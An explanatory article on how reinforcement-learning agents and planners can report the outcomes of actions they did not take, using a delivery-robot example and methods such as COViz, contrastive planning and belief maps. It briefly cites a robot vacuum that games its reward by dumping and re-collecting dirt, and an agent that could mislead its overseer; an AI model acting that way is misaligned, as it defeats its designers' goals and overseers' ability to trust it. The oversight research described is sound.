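# Explaining an agent's counterfactual predictions to people: how AI agents can report the outcomes of actions they did not take

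## What it means to ask an agent about actions it did not take

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include game-playing programs, warehouse robots, self-driving cars, and the language-model systems that now write software and carry out tasks on the web. When an agent chooses one action over others, people who supervise it or work next to it may want to know what the other actions would have led to, and what the agent expected them to lead to. A counterfactual outcome is what would follow, or would have followed, from an action the agent did not choose.

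Researchers in explainable AI and AI safety both want agents to be able to report the outcomes of actions they did not take. Explainable AI researchers want users to understand a system well enough to work with it, and to trust it only as far as they should. Safety researchers want to improve oversight, since someone who knows what an agent expected from its other options is more likely to notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal. The available methods differ a good deal, partly because asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently can mean several things.

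### States, actions, policies and values

Most of the work concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) lay out the standard vocabulary in their survey, *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. A state describes the situation from which the agent chooses, and an action is one of the things it can do there. After each action, the agent enters a new state and may receive a reward, which is a positive or negative number. A transition function gives the new state or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every state. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but a reinforcement learner acquires it from experience. In modern systems, the policy is stored in the weights of a neural network, so people can't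 simply read it.

Some actions pay only later, so an agent needs a way to score an action by its long-run results. This is the Q-value. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, define it in the usual way. The Q-value of action a in state s, under policy π, is the total reward to expect if the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on:

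Q^π(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E is the average over all possible random outcomes, R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that chooses actions by comparing Q-values needs a Q-value for every option, including the ones it will reject, so Q-values are an obvious place to look for what the agent expected from an action it did not take.

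Agents get these numbers in two ways. A model-free agent learns values or actions directly from the rewards it has collected, without an explicit model of how the world moves from one state to the next. A model-based agent has such a model, called a transition model (many authors call it a world model), and plans by running it forward. The two kinds of agent can make identical choices but have very different information to report.

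### A delivery robot at a junction

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A delivery robot stands at a junction where two corridors lead to the same office. The short corridor takes 4 steps, but its floor is wet on one run in four, and the robot always falls on a wet floor. The long corridor takes 8 steps and is always dry. The robot cannot see from the junction whether the floor is wet. A delivery scores +10, a fall −10 and each step −1. A fall ends the run without a delivery, and the 4 steps still count against the score. There is no discounting.

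| Route | What happens | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Delivery | 75% | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Short | Fall | 25% | −10 − 4 = −14 |
| Long | Delivery | 100% | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The Q-value of the short corridor is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−14) = 1, and the long corridor's is 2. The robot takes the long corridor, delivers, and scores 2. Later, somebody checks the short corridor and finds it was dry the whole time, so the short route would have scored 6 on that run.

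If the robot is model-free, then after many runs it has stored two numbers for this junction, 1 and 2, and it has no representation of water or falling. If it is model-based, it has a transition model with a one-in-four chance of a fall, and it calculates the 1 from that. Saying that the robot "expected" 1 means only that it had stored or calculated this number.

### Who asked for such explanations

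The practice of asking agents about actions they did not take grew out of wider research on keeping AI systems under control. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out much of that research. It divides work on robust AI into verification (does the system meet its formal requirements?), validity (were those the right requirements?), security against tampering, and control by people once the system is running. Explanations of rejected alternatives are not among its priorities, but one of its examples shows how they might be useful. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for the dirt it picks up, and that can also empty its container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Someone who watched it for a minute would see only a busy machine, but they would spot the faulty reward at once if they could see that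 the robot rates dumping the dirt above leaving a clean floor alone.

The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI safety. The institute's later announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists a grant for a project on "making AI systems explain their decisions to humans".

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the problem of informed oversight, which is how to train a system to take actions that an overseer can accurately assess. Its example is a system that writes novels. A human judge far cleverer than the system may still fail to notice that it has lifted a plot from an obscure book, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. The system therefore has to help the overseer. The paper takes up a suggestion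 by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the system should output both an action and a report that helps the overseer judge the action. For the novel, the report might list the works the novel borrows from, and the training should favour an informative report even when the information lowers the novel's mark.

Taylor and colleagues leave open what the report should contain in general, and they doubt that anyone could list in advance every kind of misbehaviour it would need to expose. The report could state what the system expected from its other options, though they do not propose this. The closest example in their survey of earlier work is an experiment in which human trainers could see the actions a learning agent was most likely to take next. Training went faster, but a later attempt at something similar had mixed results.

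*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), Richard Mallah's catalogue of research topics for the Future of Life Institute, includes reporting the options an agent rejected. Mallah writes that monitoring can help people understand what an agent is doing, why, and "what alternatives it has considered". Under the same heading he separately lists methods that summarise an agent's possible future states, displays of the factors that matter for a decision with their projected values, and reports on what would have had to be different for the agent to decide differently. A supervisor who learns that the delivery robot considered the short corridor still needs to know what it expected to happen there to judge whether its reasons were good. Mallah also notes that any agent of interest generates far more information than a person can take in, so someone has to decide how much to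 report. He suggests that dialogue eases this problem because people can ask for more where they need it.

Mallah's catalogue borrows openly from the agenda by Taylor and colleagues and from several others, so no single document should be credited with the idea. These documents don't all mean the same thing by explanation. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later agenda, explaining an AI system means "explaining the counterfactual dependencies of its decisions". An explanation of this kind tells people what the decision depended on, which is different from telling them how the other option would have turned out. The same agenda compares an AI system to a corporation, which society requires to keep records so that outsiders can catch bad patterns before they do harm.

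By 2026 the request had moved from research agendas into law and guidance for companies. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives affected people a right to a meaningful explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken". In May 2026 Singapore convened AI developers, government institutes and academics to agree on safety research priorities, and the group's work on agents includes a principle of legibility. Good logs let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. Legibility also requires that operators, users and outsiders can follow the agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. The list does not include what the agent expected from the plans it dropped, although an account of its planning would be incomplete without this.

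### Why people ask "why this rather than that?"

The case for this kind of explanation in the safety agendas rests on what an overseer needs. A separate case rests on how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some other event Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

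The finding fits with why people ask for explanations. They mostly ask about things that seem abnormal or unexpected to them, and they want to understand the person or system better so that they can predict it next time. Someone who expected the robot to come out of the short corridor and saw it come out of the long one already has the short corridor as a foil.

People often leave the foil implicit. In Miller's example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it closed, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't switch on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too. People are good at guessing the foil from tone and context, but a machine has to infer it or ask. Someone who asks a robot "Why did you take the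 long corridor?" might mean rather than the short one. But they might instead think the robot should have waited until the floor had been checked, in which case the risk of a fall in the short corridor doesn't answer their question.

Once the foil is settled, the explainer's job is easier because only the difference between fact and foil needs explaining. The robot's long corridor adds 4 steps, which loses 4 points. It also removes a one-in-four chance of a fall. A fall turns a +10 into a −10, so removing that chance is worth a quarter of 20, or 5 points, which is more than the 4 points lost. The explanation can leave out everything the two routes share, such as the reward for the delivery itself or the location of the office. Miller cautions that people get less from probabilities than from causes, so "The floor there is sometimes wet" will probably help most listeners more than "25%".

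According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people ask these questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and the answer is an unbroken causal story. This is a minor exception for agents. A more serious limit is that someone who asks "why" wants reasons, and a counterfactual outcome is only a result. Amitai and colleagues developed a method that shows people what would have followed from another action, but they concede that it does not directly answer the original "why". The viewer sees both results and has to infer what the agent prefers.

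### Three readings of one question

A person who asks the robot "What if you had taken the short corridor?" could want to know at least three things, and each has its own correct answer.

The asker may want the robot's prediction, which is 1. An engineer could check that answer against the stored value or the calculation inside the robot, and the condition of the floor that day would be irrelevant. A report is faithful if it matches what the agent in fact computed or expected, whether or not the expectation was correct. Suppose the robot had wrongly put the chance of a fall at 50%. The short corridor would then have had an expected value of −4, and a faithful report would give −4. That figure is badly wrong about the corridor, but the engineer needs it to trace the error to the robot's estimate of the chance of a fall.

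The asker may instead want to know what would have happened this time. The answer is 6, which can be checked by inspecting the floor, but the robot could not have known it at the junction. The 6 does not refute the 1, because the 1 is an average over dry and wet runs, and no single trip down that corridor scores 1. Someone who hears only "6" will conclude that the robot chose badly. In hindsight the robot did lose 4 points, but its choice was right given what it could know. An accident investigator or an insurer may well still need the 6.

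Third, the asker may want to know what the robot would have done in a different situation. If the chance of a fall is p, the short corridor is worth 6 − 20p, which exceeds 2 when p is below 0.2. So the robot would have taken the short corridor if the floor had been wet on fewer than one run in five. The robot would also have taken it on the day in question if a sensor had shown that the floor was dry. This answer describes the robot's policy and helps people guess what the robot will do next week, but it doesn't predict how any trip would end.

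Much of the literature uses "counterfactual explanation" for an answer about a different situation rather than a different action, which invites confusion. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) searches for the smallest change to a state that makes the agent choose another action. For example, when a ghost is removed from a Pacman screen, the agent takes the fastest path to a pill, which it had not taken before. The altered screen, a counterfactual state, shows that the ghost mattered to the choice. It does not show the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the agent had taken that path with the ghost still there. Gajcin and Dusparic also define counterfactual explanations by the changed input, and they list methods that contrast outcomes as a separate type.

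The phrase "a different action" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one changed choice or a changed policy. For one changed choice, Amitai and colleagues force the agent to take the alternative action once and then let it follow its own policy, as in the definition of the Q-value. Under a changed policy, the agent would act differently every time the situation came up. A robot that always takes the short corridor can expect to earn 100 points over a hundred deliveries and fall about 25 times, while the actual robot earns 200 points. A manager deciding whether to keep the robot in service cares about the 25 falls, which a question about a single choice does not reveal.

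Forcing a single action can also answer a different question from the one the person asked. Suppose the robot chooses afresh at every step, and its policy is to turn back whenever it is in the short corridor. If it is forced to take the first step in, it will step straight out again, walk the long way round, and deliver after 10 steps for a score of 0. That is a true counterfactual outcome of the forced step, but the person who asked about the short corridor wanted to know the outcome of the whole trip through it.

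### Where the answer could come from

Researchers have tried four ways to find the answer. One is to run the agent down both routes in a simulator and show people what happens on each, as Amitai and colleagues do with a simulated car on a motorway. For the robot, a viewer would watch one trip down each corridor, and the short trip would end in a delivery or a fall, depending on the simulated floor.

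Another is what the agent itself has learned to expect. The robot already has its two values, 1 and 2, and a designer can have it learn each value in parts, so that it can report separately what it expected from steps, falls and deliveries.

Other researchers build a causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) bases its explanations on structural causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and by random noise. For the robot, the equations would link the wet floor to the fall and the fall to the lost delivery. Such a model can also be updated with the observation that the floor was dry, a step needed to get from 1 to 6. The formal definition of a counterfactual is part of this approach.

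The most recent option is to have a language model explain an agent's choice in words. The model may be explaining another agent's choice or its own.

These four views disagree on three points. The first is whether the agent has a prediction about the rejected action at all. A model-free robot that had learned only "go left at this junction", with no values attached, would have nothing to report about the short corridor, and a prediction from a simulator or a causal model would not be the robot's. The second is whether a report can be trusted, since the agent could be mistaken or could mislead its overseer. The third is whether the reports help. It remains to be shown that people who have seen the alternatives predict the agent better, or catch more of its mistakes, than people who have only watched it work.

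## Simulating both courses of action and showing the difference

One way to find out what would have happened in the short corridor is to send the robot down it in a simulator. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) favours this approach, arguing that non-experts mostly care about what the agent's behaviour will lead to and whether the agent rates those results as good or bad. The paper compares this with an earlier method by Hayes and Shah, which lists the conditions under which an agent tends to take each action. Such a list describes what the agent does but not why. If users can see where the chosen course and the alternative lead, they can work out a reason from the difference.

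To compare two courses of action this way, the designer needs a simulator or a transition model, a policy to run in it, and a way to present the differences. The designer can treat the agent's neural network as a black box that takes in states and gives out actions, though in practice most of these methods also use a few numbers from the agent, usually Q-values, to decide which alternative to run or which moments to show.

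### Turning a question into a second policy

Van der Waa and colleagues explain their method with a small grid world. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right, avoiding traps, a forest, and a monster that approaches once the agent enters one part of the grid. The agent's state consists of its coordinates and the contents of the neighbouring tiles. It receives a small penalty for each step, a slightly larger one for a forest tile, a large one for a trap or the monster, and a large reward for reaching the goal. Most users could do little with these raw states and rewards.

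The method therefore first uses a set of classifiers (programs trained to recognise whether a description applies) to translate each state into yes-or-no statements such as "next to a forest" or "next to a wall". A second set predicts the outcome of an action in that situation, such as reaching the goal or landing in a trap, and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The classifiers can learn while the agent is exploring, but they don't affect its behaviour because the agent never uses them.

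The next step is to build the foil. In the example, a user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then going up. The method turns the second half of the question into a policy by adding two sets of Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the values the agent has learned. Q_I contains bonuses for the actions the user asked about, which here are going right and, once there is a wall to the right, going up. The agent chooses actions from the sum, Q_f, in its usual way, which gives the foil policy. Each bonus must be big enough to overcome the agent's preference for its own action, and the parameter ε sets the extra margin.

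The bonuses fade with distance from the state the user asked about. Each one carries a weight

w = exp(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance from that state and σ is a number the designer picks. The weight is 1 at the state itself, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. Van der Waa and colleagues recommend simulating at least 3σ steps, because by then the bonus has almost vanished and the agent is back on its own policy. A separate discount factor for the bonuses controls how far ahead the foil policy looks. When it is near zero, the agent takes the suggested action wherever the bonus is large enough. When it is near one, the agent may do something else first if that creates more chances to take the suggested action later.

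The printed formula for the bonus does not quite match this description. It subtracts the chosen action's reward from the foil action's reward. When the foil action earns less, the difference is negative and would push the agent away from the foil. The formula also includes a factor that is zero when the bonus discount factor is zero, which would remove the foil altogether. Anyone implementing the method should follow the description in the text.

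Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for changing the values instead of forcing the agent to make the moves in the question, though forcing them would be simpler. First, the agent can still depart from the user's suggestion when another action would earn more reward in the long run. If going right would put it in a trap, and the penalty outweighs the bonus, it can step around the trap and then continue right. Second, because the agent still chooses actions by its own mechanism, the simulation shows how this particular agent would behave, whereas forced moves would show only where the user's instructions lead. The drawback is that users may not get exactly the foil they asked for, and they may not notice.

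The method simulates both policies from the same state using a transition model. If the environment doesn't come with one, a separate machine-learning model has to learn it, which adds errors. At each step, the method can keep only the most probable next state, which gives a single path for each policy. Alternatively, it can keep every possible next state with its probability, which gives a Markov chain (a network of states with probabilities on the steps between them).

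Finally, the classifiers translate both paths into situations and outcomes, and the method removes from the agent's list everything that is also on the foil's list, leaving only what is unique to the agent's policy. A fuller version also lists what is unique to the foil. A template turns the lists into sentences about the situations the agent will meet and the good and bad outcomes. Because the lists are sets, they ignore order and quantity. If both paths cross the forest, the explanation leaves the forest out, even if one path crosses a single forest tile and the other crosses ten.

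Van der Waa and colleagues illustrated the method only on this grid and ran a pilot survey about which sample explanations people preferred. They left complex environments, where simulating several policies could require a lot of computation, to later work.

### The delivery robot, step by step

The delivery robot's learned values at the junction are 2 for the long corridor and 1 for the short one. A user asks why it didn't take the short corridor. If ε is 1, the bonus at the junction is twice the gap between the two values, which is 2. Q_f for the short corridor is then 1 + 2 = 3, so the robot takes it.

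If the robot chooses only once, at the junction, that choice settles the route. If it would otherwise turn back inside the short corridor, the bonus must continue along the corridor. With ε at 1, the robot follows the user's suggestion wherever the weight is above 0.5. If σ is 1 step, the weight is only 0.37 one step into the corridor, so the robot turns around. If σ is 4 steps, the weights after one, two and three steps are 0.94, 0.78 and 0.57, so the robot walks the whole corridor.

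Now suppose the classifiers recognise the two corridors, a wet floor, a delivery and a fall. The comparison depends heavily on whether the method keeps only the likeliest path:

| | Likeliest path only | All possible paths |
|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | Long corridor, delivery | Long corridor, delivery (100%) |
| Short corridor | Short corridor, delivery | Short corridor, delivery (75%), wet floor and fall (25%) |
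| Unique to the short corridor | Short corridor | Short corridor, wet floor, fall |

The floor is usually dry, so the most likely trip down the short corridor ends in a delivery. The other route also ends in a delivery, so the comparison leaves out that shared outcome and shows the user only that the routes use different corridors. If the outcomes included trip length, the short corridor would look better and the robot would seem to have made a mistake. The robot avoided the short corridor only because of the risk of a fall, which the explanation omits because a fall is unlikely. The same would happen with any agent that goes out of its way to avoid an improbable disaster, which is a serious problem if the explanation is meant for safety. When the comparison includes all possible paths, the wet floor and the fall appear only for the short corridor, and the user can see what the robot was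 avoiding.

### Showing both courses on video

Amitai and colleagues show people the outcomes on video instead of translating them into concepts. In their method, COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), the agent drives a green car on a simulated motorway and can speed up, slow down, move left, move right or do nothing. At every state, the program saves the simulation, makes the car take its second-best action, and records the next seven states while the agent drives on under its own policy. It then reloads the saved state and continues with the action the agent chose. In the video, a red rectangle starts around the green car and moves away from it as the two courses diverge.

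This produces an alternative for every moment of every drive, far more than anyone would watch. To pick the most informative ones, Amitai and colleagues compare the two states that the car reaches at the end of the recorded stretch:

Importance = |V(end of chosen course) − V(end of alternative course)|

V is the agent's estimate of its future reward from a given state. A moment ranks highly if, by this estimate, the alternative would have left the agent much better or worse off. In the COViz user studies, each agent ran 200 times and people saw four of these moments. COViz uses the agent's values to choose both the alternative and the moment, but viewers see neither number.

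The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A real motorway can't be reset this way, and not every simulator can be either. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, connected their explanation software to a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme and had to add a function that resets it to any intermediate state, so that the agent could try other actions from there.

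### Making a new plan that includes the foil

The third variant comes from automated planning. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, using a written model of what each action requires and changes. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, meaning they asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan at all. The researchers sorted the contrastive questions into seven types, which cover adding, removing, replacing, reordering and rescheduling actions.

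Each type of question corresponds to a constraint. The method adds the constraint to the planning model and has the same planner solve the new problem. It then checks the resulting plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side, using colours to mark actions as new, missing, rescheduled or unchanged. The user can accept either plan or ask another question about the new one.

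In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have two pallets to deliver. In the original plan, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets, which takes about 20 minutes. After preparing the last shelf, Tom moves to another location, and a user might ask why. To forbid the move, the method adds a fact, "this move has not happened", which is true at the start, would become false if Tom made the move, and must be true at the end. The best plan the planner finds without the move takes 23.5 minutes, because Tom is standing where Jerry needs to unload and has to go back and deliver the second pallet himself. The comparison shows that the purpose of the move was to let Jerry through.

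The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the point of the question. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom did not prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a 23-minute plan in which he prepares the shelf and then carries on much as before, without using it for either delivery. They then required the action to contribute to a goal, and the planner found a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. A user who sees these plans might conclude that shelf 4 is useless, but the planner may have failed to find a good use for it.

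A test of whether the approach was fast enough for conversation used 840 random questions about standard planning problems. The planner failed to find a plan in time for 86 of them. For the rest, the median extra waiting time was below 4 seconds on every problem. On the harder problems, the foil often led to a better plan than the original. In one case the total duration dropped from 256 to 171. Planners rarely find the best possible plan on hard problems, and an added constraint can happen to steer the search toward a better one. So in some cases the correct answer to "why A rather than B?" is that the planner overlooked B, and this method can reveal this. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same cycle of constraint, new plan and comparison to systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change.

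### Comparing whole policies

Users sometimes ask about a whole policy rather than a single decision, for example when choosing between two self-driving cars or deciding whether to install an update. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by whether they explain an action, a sequence of behaviour or a whole policy. Simulation can work for whole policies too, but two policies may choose the same action in almost every situation, so the difficulty is finding the situations where they differ.

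COViz builds on a method that Amitai and Amir (2021) developed in *I Don't Think So*. One agent, the leader, acts in the simulator while the program checks at each state what a second agent would do. When they disagree, the second agent follows its own policy for a fixed number of steps, 5 in the game Frogger and 10 in a motorway simulation. The program then returns the second agent to the state where they disagreed, and the leader continues. Afterwards the two agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

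Many disagreements between agents make little difference to the outcome. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right, each may rate the other's action as a bad mistake, even though both can end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by the states the agents end up in, not by the actions they chose. They put the two agents' valuations on a common scale and add them for each final state, so a disagreement ranks highest when both agents consider one final state good and the other bad.

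*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same splitting procedure and then looks for a pattern in the final states. In Gajcin and Dusparic's example, which compares a cautious and a fast driving policy, the output lists the variables that one policy prefers to keep smaller or larger than the other. Such a list is much shorter than a set of videos, but it only helps people who know what the variables stand for.

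Another approach is to calculate each policy's expected results over the whole task. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) considers a robot that has to cross a building quickly while avoiding collisions and staying out of private areas. For each objective, the method looks for a policy that does better by a set amount, solving the planning problem again with a limit on that quantity, such as a maximum expected travel time. The alternatives are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy improves on one objective without doing worse on another. The method then uses a template to explain what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the gain was not worth the loss. In one example, the agent rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. In this style, the delivery robot would explain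 that the short corridor saves 4 steps but adds 0.25 expected falls, which is close to its real reason.

Two policies can also differ in too many places for anyone to follow. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) therefore searches for an improved policy while limiting how much it can differ from the current one, and explains the new policy by the difference in expected outcomes. This limit makes the new policy easier to explain, but may exclude better policies.

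### The choices behind a simulation

These methods run different experiments even when the user's question is the same.

| Method | Foil | What follows the foil | How far ahead | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Waa and colleagues | The user's suggestion | A gradual return to the agent's policy | At least 3σ steps | Situations and outcomes unique to one course |
| Amitai and colleagues | The agent's second-best action | The agent's policy, immediately | 7 states | Video of both courses |
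| Krarup and colleagues | A constraint from the user's question | A new plan | Until the goal | Two plans with differences in colour |
| Amitai and Amir | Another agent's action | The other agent's policy | 5 or 10 steps | Video of both agents |
| Sukkerd and colleagues | A policy that does better on one objective | The same policy throughout | The whole task | Expected gains and losses |

Amitai and colleagues use the second-best action as the foil because they assume it is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. They note that a designer could instead use the worst action or let the user choose. The assumption can fail. If the delivery robot could also wait at the junction, and waiting was its second-best action, a user wondering about the short corridor would see a video of the robot waiting.

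If the user doesn't name a foil, a method can consider several. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) covers agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It derives explanations from the agent's tree of goals rather than from simulation, but its rule for choosing foils could work for either. An action is a valid foil only if the agent could have taken it as the first step of another option at the same choice point. When a question names no foil, the answer combines the explanations for every valid one. A simulator would have to run every such alternative, which might produce more than the user wants to see.

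The foil can also be broader than a single action. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that takes questions through a language model, lets users ask about an action held over a period of time, a different style of behaviour, or a completely different control policy.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that forcing only a single action is a weakness of COViz, because the agent can often undo it immediately. When they tried selecting moments by the gap in Q-values between the agent's actions, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two videos were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future work, and van der Waa and colleagues' fading bonus has much the same effect.

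In the warehouse example, the result depends on how much of the original plan is kept. Suppose a user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet. If Krarup and colleagues' method replaces Tom's first shelf preparation with that action and keeps the earlier part of the plan, there is no solution, because both robots are then holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying something. If the planner may rearrange everything, Tom prepares the shelves first and loads the pallet later, and the plan takes 23.5 minutes. Both results are correct, but loading the pallet looks impossible in the first and slightly slow in the second, so the user needs to know which one they are looking at.

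Amitai and colleagues found that a short simulation doesn't leave enough time for the difference to appear, while in a long one later states increasingly influence the result. The wrong length is a worse problem for the delivery robot, because it can reverse the answer. After 4 steps on a dry day, the robot in the short corridor has delivered and the robot in the long one is only halfway. The comparison isn't fair until step 8, when both trips are over. Planning methods avoid this problem when there is a definite goal, but driving on a motorway has no natural end.

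A single simulated path is easy to follow, but it can mislead by leaving out rare outcomes, as in the dry corridor example. Expected values include those outcomes but don't show what any particular run would look like. If a single rollout picks its outcomes at random, designers also have to decide whether both courses of action should get the same random events. For example, if other drivers on a simulated motorway brake at random and a car brakes in one run but not the other, viewers will attribute the difference to the agent's action.

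*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training. Its counterfactual world models use what the agent observed to predict what would have happened under a different action with the same randomness, which separates the effect of the action from luck. The paper uses these models to help agents learn, but explanations could use them too. For the delivery robot on the day the floor was dry, comparing the two actions under the same luck gives 6 against 2, while comparing their averages gives 1 against 2.

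### Whose prediction is it?

The main objection to simulation is that it shows what the designer's simulator predicts, which may not be what the agent expected. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) raise this objection against van der Waa and colleagues' method. They give several reasons why a forward simulation can differ from what an agent has learned. The environment may involve chance, or it may have changed since training, which is common when it includes other agents. The learning algorithm may have systematic biases, or the agent may have learned from an unrepresentative store of past experience.

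Their blackjack example illustrates the last of these. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed collection of past hands, then compared simulations of each agent with what it had learned to expect. The poorly trained agent overestimated its chance of going bust if it took another card, so it stopped drawing too early. A simulation can show the agent stopping early, but it can't show the overestimate that explains why, because the simulated cards follow the real odds. In another test, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. The simulation gave the same result every time because the system has no randomness, but the agent saw only a coarse version of its position and had learned to expect a range of futures. The two predictions differed even though the agent had not made an error.

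The same thing can happen with the robot at the junction that wrongly puts the chance of a fall at 50% and so values the short corridor at −4. A simulator with the true odds would still show the long corridor as the better route, so the robot's choice would look right and an engineer would miss the error. If building work later lengthened the long corridor to 10 steps, its value would drop to 0, and the robot would keep using it even though the short one was worth more.

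Those who favour simulation reasonably reply that expectations and outcomes address different questions. Amitai and colleagues point out that methods based on the agent's expected rewards do not show the actual outcomes of its actions. They see the two as complementary, using simulation to answer "what if?" and the agent's expectations to answer "why?". Van der Waa and colleagues also use the agent's own values in their simulation. These values drive both policies and can supply the agent's rating of each simulated state.

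Krarup and colleagues' method reuses the planner and model that produced the original plan. Its prediction for the alternative a user asks about therefore comes from the agent's own model, and any mistake in that model carries over to the new plan. The same would hold for any model-based agent whose designer runs the rollouts in the agent's own transition model. But the planner only works out the alternative when somebody asks, so the comparison cannot show that it considered and rejected that alternative while making the original plan. Krarup and colleagues accept that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process.

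The objection holds for a model-free agent, because its simulated future is evidence about the world and its policy but not about what it expected. That evidence is enough for a user deciding whether to rely on the agent. A supervisor who wants to find out whether the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or working from a false belief also needs to compare the simulation with what the agent expected, and an ordinary Q-value provides only a single number for that comparison. From the −4, the engineer could tell that something was wrong with how the robot valued the short corridor, but not that it had overestimated the chance of a fall.

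## Reporting what the agent itself learned to expect

One way to trace such an error is to have the agent learn the outcomes behind each action's value, as well as the value itself, so that it can report them. On this view, an explanation has to include the expectations that led to the choice, even if they were wrong, because an overseer most needs to see the wrong ones.

Yau and colleagues also cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to what the person intended. They ask which future states made one action look better than another, not how a network turns its input into a Q-value. They also prove that the finished Q-values are not enough in general to recover those states, so the agent has to record them while it learns.

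### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues give the agent a second table, H, in addition to its table of Q-values. For each state and action, H holds the number of times the agent expects to visit each state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted. They call this a belief map.

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent adjusts one Q-value after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

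Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that followed, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and α is the fraction of the gap that each update closes. The belief map follows the same rule, with a count in place of the reward:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair the agent has just visited and a 0 everywhere else. Since both tables learn from the same steps in the same proportions, an unlucky run of experience distorts both in the same way. Suppose that each pair (x, y) always earns the same reward R(x, y) and that both tables start at zero. Then after every update

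Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, y] × R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The proof is by induction. The two sides are equal at the start because both are zero, and each update blends old and new terms identically on both sides, so they stay equal.

For the delivery robot at the junction, the map for the short corridor would contain 4 steps, 0.75 deliveries and 0.25 falls. Multiplying these by their rewards and adding the results gives the Q-value, −4 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 1. For the robot with the wrong odds, the map would contain 4 steps, 0.5 deliveries and 0.5 falls, which gives −4. The engineer can see from this map that the robot expected to fall half the time.

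To contrast two actions, Yau and colleagues subtract the second-best action's map from the best action's. They tried this in Taxi, a small grid game where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the subtraction showed two different routes that the agent rated equally good. In another, it showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place.

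The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. In blackjack, the reward depends on the dealer's hand as well as the player's, so Yau and colleagues had to add separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The table H also grows quickly. In Taxi, which has 500 states and 6 actions, Q has 3,000 entries, but a full H would have 9 million (3,000 × 3,000).

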